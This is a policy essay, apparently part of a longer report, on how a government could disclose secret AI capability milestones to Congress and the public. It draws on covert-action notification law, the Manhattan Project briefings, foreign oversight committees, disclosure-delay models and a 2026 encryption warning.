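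Congress can also try to release classified information itself. The intelligence committee in either chamber can vote to do so, and if the president objects, the full chamber decides. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to release a memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved of the memo and did not object. Neither chamber is known to have overruled a president this way, so the procedure is mainly a bargaining tool.

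An inspector general could review the division before the notice goes out, or soon afterward if time is short. He would have a clearance and could compare the summary with the full results, so he might catch a summary like Anthropic's in August. But the president can remove him. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

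An outside evaluator would probably understand the test results better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among an evaluator's requirements and rules out equity in the company under evaluation. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it could lose access if it criticizes redactions. During the 2026 assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

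An evaluator with access to the evidence must also be asked to judge how it is divided between the summary and the annex. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said it had not reviewed whether the company was right to leave out non-public evidence. A law on capability notices would have to assign that job explicitly. The evaluator of a state program would also need a security clearance, which the executive grants and can withdraw.

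The law could at least give the evaluator the same right METR had to disclose publicly whether a conclusion depended on withheld evidence. A rival would learn very little from this, but a legislator outside the committees would know the annex was worth requesting.

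## Compartmented briefings to a few legislators

Every member of the responsible committees and dozens of their staff could read a classified annex. A president who thinks that is too many people can instead give a compartmented briefing, in which officials tell only named people, who may not pass on what they hear. American presidents have long briefed congressional leaders on covert operations this way. The law on those operations, which Deeks took as her model for AI, sets out a president's duties to the legislators he tells and to those he leaves out.

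### The covert action statute

*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) normally requires the president to report each finding, his written decision that a covert operation is necessary, to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. He may tell only the Gang of Eight, plus any other congressional leaders he chooses, if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Justice Department's 1986 opinion on the Iran arms sales shows that "timely" can be interpreted very loosely.

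A president who limits notice to the eight must give his reasons in writing. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to all members of the two committees or send the eight a new statement of why he can't. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the law sets no limit on the number of renewals. Had this rule applied to President Bush's warrantless surveillance, eight renewals would have let him keep the full committees out until the press revealed the program. The renewals go only to the eight, so the excluded members have no right to see the reasons for excluding them.

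The president must still tell those members that he has given a finding to the eight alone, and must include a general description of it, which can be as vague as his reasons for secrecy require. He must also record which legislators he told and when. The record gives investigators a short list after a leak and stops a leader from later denying that she attended. It does not settle arguments like the one over what Nancy Pelosi heard about waterboarding, because the section does not require a transcript.

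If a law on capability notices copied these rules, the message to excluded members would itself reveal information. If a program sent notices only when it reached a milestone, forty committee members who heard that the eight had received a notice would know that the program had reached a milestone, though not which one.

The existing statute would seldom apply to a milestone. It covers activities meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role, and it excludes intelligence gathering and traditional military activities. Building a research system in a laboratory does not influence conditions abroad. Secretly using the system to sabotage a foreign network might count, since the reporting rules extend to cyber capabilities used in covert action (Congressional Research Service, 2019), but that might happen a year after the system passed the milestone.

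The section also bans covert action intended to influence American politics. Deeks suggests that Congress consider a similar ban for high-risk AI, partly to limit the government's use of deepfakes. She also thinks a notice law would probably lead administrations to have lawyers from several agencies review AI plans before notifying Congress, as they already do with draft findings on covert action. If she is right, even a notice to eight legislators who stayed silent would make more people inside the executive branch examine the plan.

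### From eight committees to eight people

Until the mid-1970s the CIA told a few senior members of Congress about covert operations informally, if it told anyone. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974, which followed revelations about the agency's work against Chile's government, replaced this custom with a legal duty. The number of legislators with a claim to be told rose quickly and then fell:

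| Date | Change | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Hughes-Ryan Amendment | Six committees |
| 1976–77 | Each chamber creates an intelligence committee | Eight committees, with roughly 200 seats |
| 1980 | Intelligence Oversight Act | Two committees, with about 30 members, or the Gang of Eight |
| 2010 | Intelligence authorization act | The same, with a general description for excluded committee members |

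William Colby, who ran the CIA when Hughes-Ryan took effect, wrote in his memoirs that every new project reported under it leaked. This is the best historical evidence for the critics, but it comes from an unusual year. In 1975 two congressional committees were investigating the CIA and reporters were hunting for its secrets. Officials in the executive branch also knew about the projects.

In 1980 Congress reduced the number of legislators who had to be told about covert operations, but generally required that they be told in advance, while they could still object. Hughes-Ryan had let presidents report an operation after it began. The same trade may make sense for capability notices, since a program that has put a system into use is harder to redirect than one that has just finished testing it.

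The bargain depended on the executive's good faith. After the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbors in 1984 and senators complained that it had misled them, the agency's director, William Casey, signed an informal agreement with the Senate intelligence committee on how he would report covert actions. In 1986 they added a promise that he would notify the committee before any operation supplied "significant military equipment" for the first time. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), they reportedly agreed on this several months after President Reagan had signed the finding on missile sales to Iran, so Casey made the promise while under an order to hide some arms shipments from the committee.

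Congress responded in 1991 with a law that required findings to be in writing and barred presidents from approving an operation after the fact. The law didn't set a deadline for late notice. The Senate had voted for a 48-hour deadline in 1988, but it never became law.

In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to take away the president's power to limit notice to the eight. The White House threatened a veto, and the 2010 law left the power in place. The notes to section 3093 show that the law added the requirement to report findings in writing, the 180-day review and the general description. These changes make a president explain himself more often without adding anyone to the group that can question him.

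### The seven who knew about the bomb

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for telling a few legislators about a secret technology program. Until 1944 the War Department funded it from Army accounts with uninformative names, such as "Expediting Production". The project was becoming too expensive to hide that way without help from Congress.

On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson went to the office of House Speaker Sam Rayburn with General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research. The majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin, were also there. Stimson went through the history and cost of the atomic bomb project, Bush explained the science, and Marshall described what the weapon could mean for the war. They warned that Germany might build it first. Martin recalled in his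 memoirs that they wanted another $1.6 billion approved without any sign of what the money was for.

In June, Stimson and Bush told much the same to four senators: Alben Barkley and Wallace White, who led the two parties, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior members of the subcommittee that handled the Army's money. All seven legislators agreed to help, and Congress voted for the funds without knowing what the money was for.

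None of the seven is known to have leaked the secret before the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, but the sample is small. Together they had kept the secret for about nine person-years. If each had had a 10% chance of leaking it in any year, there would still have been a 39% chance that none of them did. The country was also fighting a war that nearly everyone in Congress supported. During the project, Army counterintelligence investigated more than 1,500 cases of information reaching people who should not have had it, so loose talk was common among the far larger number of people who worked on the bomb.

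The seven could check almost nothing because they had no documents to study and no scientist of their own to ask. Fear of a German bomb was a large part of the case for the money, and in November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German effort was far behind. A committee with regular reports could have asked what this meant for the project, but the seven were poorly placed to do so because they had agreed to ask no questions.

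Other legislators tried to find out more. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war production, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman got a full account only after he became president. In 1945, after Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the Appropriations Committee, threatened to question the spending in public, the War Department let him and four other House appropriators tour the factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They could see that the money had bought buildings and machines, but they could not tell whether the bomb would work.

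A legislator who hears that an AI system has reached a milestone can see less evidence of it for herself. On a tour, she would see rows of computers that look the same whether the system running on them solved 31 of 40 research problems or none.

### What a briefed member can do

A legislator in a small briefing can object in private, sometimes successfully. In 2004 *Time* magazine reported that Pelosi, then House minority leader, had protested to the White House about a secret plan to help favored candidates in Iraq's coming election, and that the administration had scaled the plan back. Whether an objection works depends on whether the president cares what the legislator thinks. A party leader's objection counts for more than an ordinary committee member's because presidents need the leader's cooperation on other things.

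A briefed legislator can ask for changes, such as more human supervision or a second evaluation before the system goes into use. Officials who want support next year may agree to a modest request.

Blocking money is a stronger threat on paper. Under the U.S. Code, an intelligence agency may not spend money on an intelligence activity that Congress has refused to fund. But one leader can't refuse funds alone. The chair of an intelligence committee could write a lower figure into the classified schedule, but colleagues would ask why. None of the eight is included because of a seat on an appropriations committee. Stimson chose better in this respect in 1944, when he briefed the two senators who handled the Army's budget, although his purpose was to get funding.

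As a last resort, a member can disclose the secret in a floor speech. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there, though their own chamber can punish or expel them. Few would do it, but the possibility may make officials more willing to compromise.

A briefed member usually can't take notes away, consult staff or tell colleagues. The Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes some narrow notifications as given "without any written record or notetaking". According to its 2019 report, observers said that such notices in an earlier period were oral, often cursory, and went to the chairs and ranking members plus one or two senior staff. These restrictions are why Senator Rockefeller felt unable to evaluate the surveillance program.

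The limits on notes and advisers come mostly from conditions that the executive sets and leaders accept, and from each chamber's rules for handling secrets. The text of section 3093 forbids neither. A law on capability notices could therefore give every recipient the right to bring a cleared adviser and to keep notes in a committee safe, without telling any more legislators.

Notes would be especially useful because milestones come in a series. Suppose officials say in March that a system solved 24 of 40 problems, and in September that it solved 31. A member relying on memory may not notice that evaluators gave the system twice as long in September, or that they replaced the six hardest problems.

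### A general's remark about Mythos

A technical claim can easily change when someone repeats it from a private conversation, as happened in June 2026. At a hearing, Senator Mark Warner, one of the Gang of Eight, argued for mandatory testing of advanced AI models before release. He said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours".

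Twelve days later an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. Intelligence agencies had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and it had found some within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, an article from The Next Web, notes that the official did not say the model had exploited the flaws in that time. On social media, the remark had turned into a story that Mythos had hacked into the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traces that story to an *Economist* article that quoted Warner. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said he should have added caveats. He thought the result had surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

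It is unclear which account is closer to the truth. Warner may have repeated Rudd exactly, Rudd may have simplified, or the official may have wanted to calm people. But finding a flaw and breaking in are different capabilities, as the tests of Kimi K3 and its Chinese competitor showed. A law might well define them as separate milestones. A technical adviser in the room with Warner could have asked whether Mythos began with a password, which tools it used, how much the testers helped and what it reached. Without those answers, a senator can't tell which milestone the model has passed.

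Few offices could supply such help today. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate staff can use chatbots like ChatGPT but are not authorized to use the more advanced tools at the center of the AI safety debate. An aide who has never watched an AI system work for hours on a software project will find it harder to judge a claim that an AI system can do research unaided.

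Security rules do not prevent cleared staff from hearing about these models. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House committee staff a classified briefing on recent models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had held several such briefings that week with committees in both chambers. Officials running a state program could also brief cleared staff if they chose to, and staff who had already heard from the companies could compare the official account with what the companies told them.

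### Committees in Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany also confine secrets to a small group of legislators, but in both countries the group is a standing body.

The British Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, each House approves its own members, and the committee elects its chair. Members have staff and read highly classified papers. They generally may not examine an ongoing operation unless the prime minister agrees or the government volunteers the information, and ministers can withhold some material. The government has no general duty to tell them about an operation before it starts.

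The prime minister can also remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports to Parliament and influence when they are published. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but Parliament and the public did not see it until July 2020. A British version of the capability notice would probably reach people who understood it better than eight busy party leaders would. But it might reach them late, and they would need the prime minister's cooperation to warn anyone else.

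In Germany, the Bundestag elects the members of its Parliamentary Oversight Panel, and the government must by law inform them of events of special importance. The panel can demand files, question intelligence officers and enter the services' offices. It can also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to hire an outside expert to investigate. Each member can name a cleared aide from their party's staff, who may read the files and discuss them with the member but usually does not attend the panel's meetings.

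The panel used these powers in 2015, when it sent a task force to check which targets the foreign intelligence service had been monitoring. The task force found that they included the governments of allied countries. The service had been monitoring them for years without the panel's knowledge, so the right to look had not been enough by itself. A reform in 2016 gave the panel a permanent commissioner with a staff to investigate between meetings.

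Another German rule could address the silence that Rockefeller complained of. If two-thirds of the members present agree, the panel may publish its assessment of a particular event, and any member may then publish a dissent. A similar American rule might let six of the eight leaders state publicly that they had serious doubts about a program, without describing it. Any six would include members of both parties, so neither party could make the statement alone.

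Electing members can leave the largest opposition party without a seat. A candidate for the German panel needs a majority of the whole Bundestag, and candidates from the far-right Alternative for Germany, the largest opposition party, have failed to get one since 2021. Critics of broad notice may like having legislators screen each other, because a member of the European Parliament from that party employed the spy Jian Guo. But an overseer from the largest opposition party would have the most reason to look for abuses.

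Both committees mainly oversee the intelligence services. A defense ministry that built its own AI system might owe them no notice at all.

### Comparing the designs

The earlier model of leaks allows a rough comparison. Suppose again that 5,000 program workers produce a 2.0% yearly risk of a leak and that each person told in Congress is 100 times as likely to leak as a worker. Suppose also that officials present a misleading test result, and that, as a guess, a legislator has a 2% chance of spotting it and a technical adviser has a 20% chance.

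| Recipients | People in Congress | Added risk of a leak in the first year | Chance that someone spots the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight leaders alone | 8 | 0.3 points | 15% |
| Eight leaders with one adviser each | 16 | 0.6 points | 86% |
| Subcommittee of seven with five advisers | 12 | 0.5 points | 72% |
| Eight leaders, then both intelligence committees after 180 days | 8, then about 100 | 2.1 points | 15%, then 86% |
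| All senators, without staff | 100 | 3.8 points | 87% |

The 86% for the intelligence committees assumes that five of their staff are technical advisers. All the percentages in the last column are too high if the recipients make the same mistakes or officials hide the evidence. Even so, adding eight advisers improves checking about as much as adding 92 senators, with roughly a sixth of the added risk. An adviser who could spend three days with the test records would improve it further.

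Finding eight suitable advisers could be difficult. Most people who understand advanced AI work for the companies that build it or for the government, and the executive decides who gets a clearance. An adviser who works for one leader may also see the program as that leader's party does. The leaders could instead share a small technical office, much as the German panel shares its commissioner. But the executive could more easily win over or obstruct a single office.

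Members of a standing subcommittee would learn from experience, an advantage the table leaves out. By their fourth notice, they would know which claims had held up and which officials had exaggerated. Party leaders have too many other duties to follow a program so closely. A subcommittee could also include an appropriator.

But legislators who specialize in a secret program can become advocates for it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had 18 members, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required that it be kept "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused in the covert action statute. The committee became one of the strongest supporters of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and its staff compiled their secret history of the hydrogen bomb to show that the government had moved too slowly. Legislators who spend years on a secret AI program, and who hear mostly from the people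 building it, might also press for speed. Rotating some seats every few years would help, but it would also mean more former members who know the secret.

Briefing more legislators after a set time suits AI fairly well because keeping a capability secret quickly loses its value. Chinese models have matched American ones after seven months on average, so after 180 days a rival may be close to the same milestone. But the delay also hurts oversight, because the research system may have designed its successor by the time the committees read about it. A shorter period, such as 60 days, would be more useful, and a law could require the leaders of both parties to consent to an extension instead of letting the president renew the delay himself.

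### Briefing a whole chamber

In September 2026 Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asked for a classified AI briefing for all 100 senators. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) lists three subjects: how the administration tests advanced models before release, how it keeps chips and other technology from China, and how it would protect hospitals, power grids and other services from AI-enabled attacks. His statement gave no date and did not name the officials he wanted to hear from.

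Schumer belongs to the Gang of Eight, but he couldn't use anything he may have heard in private to persuade other senators to vote for a law. It is not publicly known whether the briefing took place. No report of it had appeared by early December, although a meeting of that size would be hard to hide from the reporters who wait outside such rooms.

Senator Bernie Sanders planned a separate private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. The speakers were outsiders, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Outside experts can teach senators what to ask about a state program, but they can't answer those questions themselves if they haven't seen the program's results.

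The kind of session Schumer wanted has a precedent. On July 11, 2023, officials including the deputy defense secretary and the director of national intelligence gave about 70 senators a classified briefing on AI, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. Several senators talked to the press, but in very general terms. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, told Fox News that "China's playing for keeps", which would have told the Chinese government nothing new.

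That discretion is mildly reassuring, but officials who expect 100 listeners probably leave out the most sensitive material. There is also little time for questions. If 70 senators shared an hour equally, each would have 51 seconds, leaving the officials no time to answer. A chamber can learn from such a session that a program has reached a milestone and that legislation may be needed, but someone else has to check the claim.

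Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg (2026), of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, object to all closed sessions on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* criticizes the nine private forums that Schumer held in 2023, mostly with people from outside government. The public and the press could not assess what technology executives told senators there, and the Senate released no full record. Hickok and Rotenberg note that even the commission on the September 11 attacks held public hearings. They believe that the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because few people outside the forums understood why the bills were needed.

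Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and bills with plenty of public hearings also fail. The forums were unclassified, so opening them was much easier to justify than opening a briefing on a secret program would be. But the objection does apply to any law that needs public support. After the classified session in 2023, Schumer told voters only that it had been "eye-opening" and a "candid, wake up call".

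## Delaying public disclosure

Delayed public disclosure means publishing a milestone after a set period or event. After the Senate's classified AI briefing in 2023, Schumer could tell voters almost nothing about it, and no rule set a date when he could tell them more. Delayed disclosure would set that date in advance. Critics of broad notice might accept it because most secrets about a capability lose value with time, and defenders might accept it because voters would eventually learn what their government had built. The two sides would still have to agree on the length of the delay and who could extend it.

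### Setting the date

The simplest law would delay disclosure for a fixed period, such as 12 months from the day evaluators confirmed the result. Everyone would know the date, and officials would have nothing to decide. But legislators would have to choose the number before knowing how valuable the milestone was. The same 12 months would apply whether rivals could match the system in four months or would need more than five years.

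The secrecy could instead end when a rival reaches the same level, since the rival would no longer need an American notice to learn that the level is achievable. But officials would probably hear of the rival's success from spies. If they published that week, the rival might realize that someone was watching its laboratories, so intelligence agencies would have a good reason to argue that the rival hadn't reached the level yet. It would be easier to check whether a commercial model had reached it. An outside evaluator could give each new commercial model a test like the government's, and officials would have to publish soon after one passed. This wouldn't work for an ability that companies hide or don't pursue.

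A third possibility is to review the secrecy every six months and end it unless someone renews it in writing. If an official forgot the review, the milestone would become public, whereas under most secrecy rules it would stay secret.

The law could combine these. For example, it could require publication after 12 months or when a commercial system passes the test, whichever comes first, and allow six-month extensions.

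The president knows most about the harm publication might do but also has the most to hide. If extensions required the consent of both parties' leaders on the intelligence committees, either party could refuse one, though leaders who had quietly approved a program might not want voters to hear about it either. A panel from several agencies would be less worried about embarrassing any one of them. Judges are independent, but they seldom overrule the executive on what would damage national security. As a compromise, the president could grant the first extension alone but need the committee leaders' consent for any more.

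Extending a delay can reveal a secret, and so can an unusually vague summary. Officials could warn in every public statement, in the same words each time, that it may omit postponed milestones, and give the committees the actual list.

### How long to wait

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of its quantities. Suppose that publishing a milestone at once would do harm C, and that this harm shrinks the longer the government waits. After t months it is C·exp(−t/τ), where the time constant τ (the Greek letter tau) is the number of months the harm takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Silence also has a price, because voters and outside experts can't correct mistakes they don't know about. If silence costs a per month, the total cost of publishing after t months is

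C·exp(−t/τ) + a·t

Waiting one more month is worthwhile as long as it reduces the harm by more than a. The two are equal at

t = τ·ln(C/(aτ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If aτ is greater than C, the best time to publish is immediately. With C = 100 and a = 5, the costs are:

| Publish after | Total cost if τ = 6 months | Total cost if τ = 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100 | 100 |
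| 3 months | 76 | 103 |
| 7 months | 66 | 110 |
| 12 months | 74 | 121 |
| 24 months | 122 | 157 |

The best delay is about 7 months when the harm fades quickly (τ = 6) and zero when it fades slowly (τ = 24). At τ = 24, the first month of waiting reduces the harm by only about 4 but causes a loss of 5, and each later month reduces the harm by less. At τ = 6, the first month reduces it by about 15. This result contradicts the usual argument from officials that a long-lived secret needs long protection. With these values of C and a, the best delay never exceeds 7.4 months, whatever the value of τ.

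The result depends heavily on the assumption that silence does 5 units of harm every month forever. If the public could influence the program only in its first year, silence would do no harm after month 12. Permanent secrecy would then do 60 units of harm in total, less than the 100 from immediate release, and would be the best option under the model in the slowly fading case.

The result also depends on the assumption that the harm decays exponentially. If the harm instead stayed at 100 for nine months and then fell to 10 once defenders finished a repair, the best delay would be nine months, at a total cost of 55. If the secret might leak anyway, waiting would achieve less than the formula implies.

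The model also works better when applied to one kind of information at a time. The public has little use for a training method, so *a* might be 0.1 instead of 5. With τ still at 24, the best delay for the method is over seven years. A government could therefore publish the capability level its system had reached long before it published the training method.

For the level, τ is perhaps nearer 6 months than 24 if Chinese companies' average lag of seven months is a guide, but it could be much longer for a program that rivals can't buy access to.

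### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers have argued for decades about how long to delay publishing flaws. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker privately and publishes later, preferably after the maker has fixed it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days and may add 14 if a fix is nearly ready.

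Disclosure deadlines seem to make companies fix flaws faster. Companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier, according to the team's figures. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment as it had been before. Google's figures cover companies that knew the team would enforce its deadlines. Companies were also getting better at repairs for other reasons, so the deadlines don't explain all of the improvement.

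The person who sets the disclosure date in this system is usually not the one the disclosure would embarrass. A maker can ask for more time, but the finder decides. In a state AI program, the executive would both hold the secret and control its release, unless the law gave someone else a say.

Even strict finders extend their deadlines when the stakes are high. In June 2017 Google's Project Zero told Intel and other chipmakers about the flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre, which affected most of the world's computers. Its 90-day deadline would have expired at the end of August, but repairs were difficult and Google eventually agreed to wait until January 9, 2018. Programmers and reporters noticed odd changes to the Linux operating system and began working out the reason, so the companies went public on January 3. Intel later told a House committee that it hadn't informed the US government's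 computer emergency team before then. It had informed some customers, including Chinese companies, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

When public disclosure of a software flaw is delayed, the maker can use the time to fix it. Nobody can patch an AI system's ability to do research unaided, so delaying disclosure of that milestone only gives the program a longer lead. The comparison with software flaws works much better for a hacking milestone, because defenders could use the months to repair the weaknesses the system had learned to exploit.

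### Deadlines for government secrets

In April 1995 President Clinton ordered that historically valuable classified records more than 25 years old would be declassified automatically in five years, whether or not anyone had reviewed them, unless agencies obtained an exemption. Agencies responded by declassifying roughly 200 million pages in each of 1996 and 1997, up from an average of about 13 million a year from 1980 to 1994.

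Clinton postponed the declassification deadline, and President George W. Bush then set it at the end of 2006, more than six years after the original date. Congress caused some of the delay by telling agencies to check old files for nuclear weapons information, which is never declassified automatically. Although the agencies missed the original deadline, they released hundreds of millions of pages while preparing for it.

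A 25-year delay is too long for overseeing AI. Officials who classify new information are supposed to choose an earlier date or event for its release if they can, and otherwise to set the delay at ten years in most cases. Even ten years is a long time in AI, since OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was only about a year old a decade before the end of 2026.

When only the president can extend a disclosure deadline, it can slip for years, as it did for the files on President Kennedy's assassination. In 1992 Congress required the government to release them in full by October 2017, unless the president certified that identifiable harm outweighed the public interest. Presidents Trump and Biden each postponed some of the releases. Trump ordered the rest released in 2025, more than seven years late, when the documents were over half a century old. If presidents could justify postponing those, they could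 surely justify postponing disclosure of an AI milestone only a year old.

Review by people outside the agency that holds the secret has worked somewhat better. Since 1996 a panel of officials from several agencies has heard appeals from people who were refused old documents, and it has released additional material from over two-thirds of the documents it has decided on. Requesters probably appeal the refusals they expect to overturn, so the rate would be lower for a random sample of secrets. Still, officials with full access to the secrets have often disagreed with the agency that wants to keep them.

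### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, three days after an American bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki, the War Department published a history of the atomic bomb project for Sunday's newspapers. Its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, had worked on the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned the history in 1944 so that it would be ready when the secret came out.

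Smyth explained how a chain reaction works, how reactors turn uranium into plutonium, and the main methods the project had used to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. He left out implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze plutonium, which made the Nagasaki bomb work. He also left out most of the engineering details a country would need to build the factories.

The reviewers followed written rules on what he could include. One rule allowed facts that competent scientists could deduce from published work once they knew the project had succeeded. Another allowed facts that about 15 scientists in a good college laboratory could discover within a year. In effect, the reviewers estimated how long each fact could be kept secret and released those that others would soon work out anyway.

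Smyth wanted the report to help citizens understand a weapon whose future they would have to decide. Groves had the more practical aim of limiting further disclosure. Thousands of people knew parts of the story and would now want to talk, and publishing an official account made the remaining secrets easier to protect because it set a clear limit on what they could say. In a foreword, Groves threatened anyone who disclosed more with the Espionage Act.

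Some American officials later thought Smyth had given away too much. Soviet publishers printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation, from which many engineers learned which approaches had worked. The Soviet translators apparently compared editions, because they kept a sentence from the first printing about a problem in the American reactors. The Princeton University Press edition had left that sentence out, which probably made it more noticeable.

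It is unclear how much time the report saved the Soviet Union. The leaders of the Soviet bomb project already had better information from spies, including a description of implosion. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the Nagasaki bomb, so withholding implosion from the American public had not kept it from the United States' main rival. The US government did not declassify the basic idea until 1951.

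Except for the handful who had been told in secret, members of Congress learned about the bomb at the same time as the public, when Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. The delay was much longer for earlier milestones. Congress and the public read about the project's first reactor 32 months after it sustained a chain reaction on December 2, 1942.

The report came too late for a debate about using the bomb, but in time for the argument over who should control atomic energy. In October 1945 supporters of a bill drafted in the War Department tried to hurry it through a House committee. Scientists, who could now discuss the subject in public, objected to the secrecy and military influence the bill would allow. The law Congress passed in 1946 gave control to a civilian commission instead, but it also imposed very strict secrecy.

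### The encryption warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". Cryptography includes the mathematical codes that protect messages, bank accounts and software updates. In their joint statement, published by the NSA, the agencies judged that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) noted the same day that the NSA didn't identify the companies or the vulnerable algorithms.

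The NSA told owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should withstand a future quantum computer. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed a faster move the same day. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a June executive order had already given agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher who was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare".

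Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves three days later. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

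*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the months-long secret to private talks over the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA then issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

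Disclosure in this case was delayed and partial, but it was not a capability notice. Because companies made the discoveries, the government could not fully control the secret, and another company might have published the same result at any time. A state program could have kept the discoveries secret for longer.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected experts' guesses about what the agencies had left out. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the two main methods protecting the web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list of algorithms the NSA wanted removed that someone might have found a way for ordinary computers to attack a common type of code based on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer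 Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such code was "broken", though he warned that cryptographers use the word more loosely than others do.

Valsorda may be wrong. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA had not described the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them is approved for use in national security systems. If Valsorda is right, the guidance revealed the most important withheld fact to experts within two days. A foreign intelligence service could have made the same inference and tested it in private.

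The public had only rumors to go on. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday a US official was assuring people that nobody was draining bank accounts and that they didn't need to hoard food. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warning. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that other specialists saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

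Some of the confusion was bad luck, because Anthropic had published separate results about the mathematics behind the new post-quantum codes two days before the warning, and many readers mixed up the two. Johnson (2026) calls the whole process "messy and confusing" in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. A single statement on December 2 could have distinguished the two discoveries and named the companies without helping an attacker much, but the companies did neither until December 5.

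Withholding the algorithms' names is easier to defend. A software company can fix a flaw secretly and send out an update, but thousands of organizations must replace their own cryptography, and they won't start until someone warns them. Complete silence would not have reduced the danger, and full details might have helped attackers before anyone had made the change. The agencies chose to tell people what to do without fully explaining why. Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will now rush the change and break important systems. Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026) reports a milder view from former CISA director Chris Krebs, who told ordinary users not to worry and everyone with systems to protect to revisit their plans.

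It is not publicly known whether officials told any legislators before December 2. VandeHei describes talks between the companies, the NSA and CAISI, the testing center that had by then stopped publishing its research, but mentions no briefing for Congress. The Gang of Eight may have had one in secret. Cloudflare, not one of the original three companies, did receive a briefing, though it is unclear from whom or when. Asking companies to stop a line of research is also a policy decision, which legislators could have discussed without learning any mathematics.

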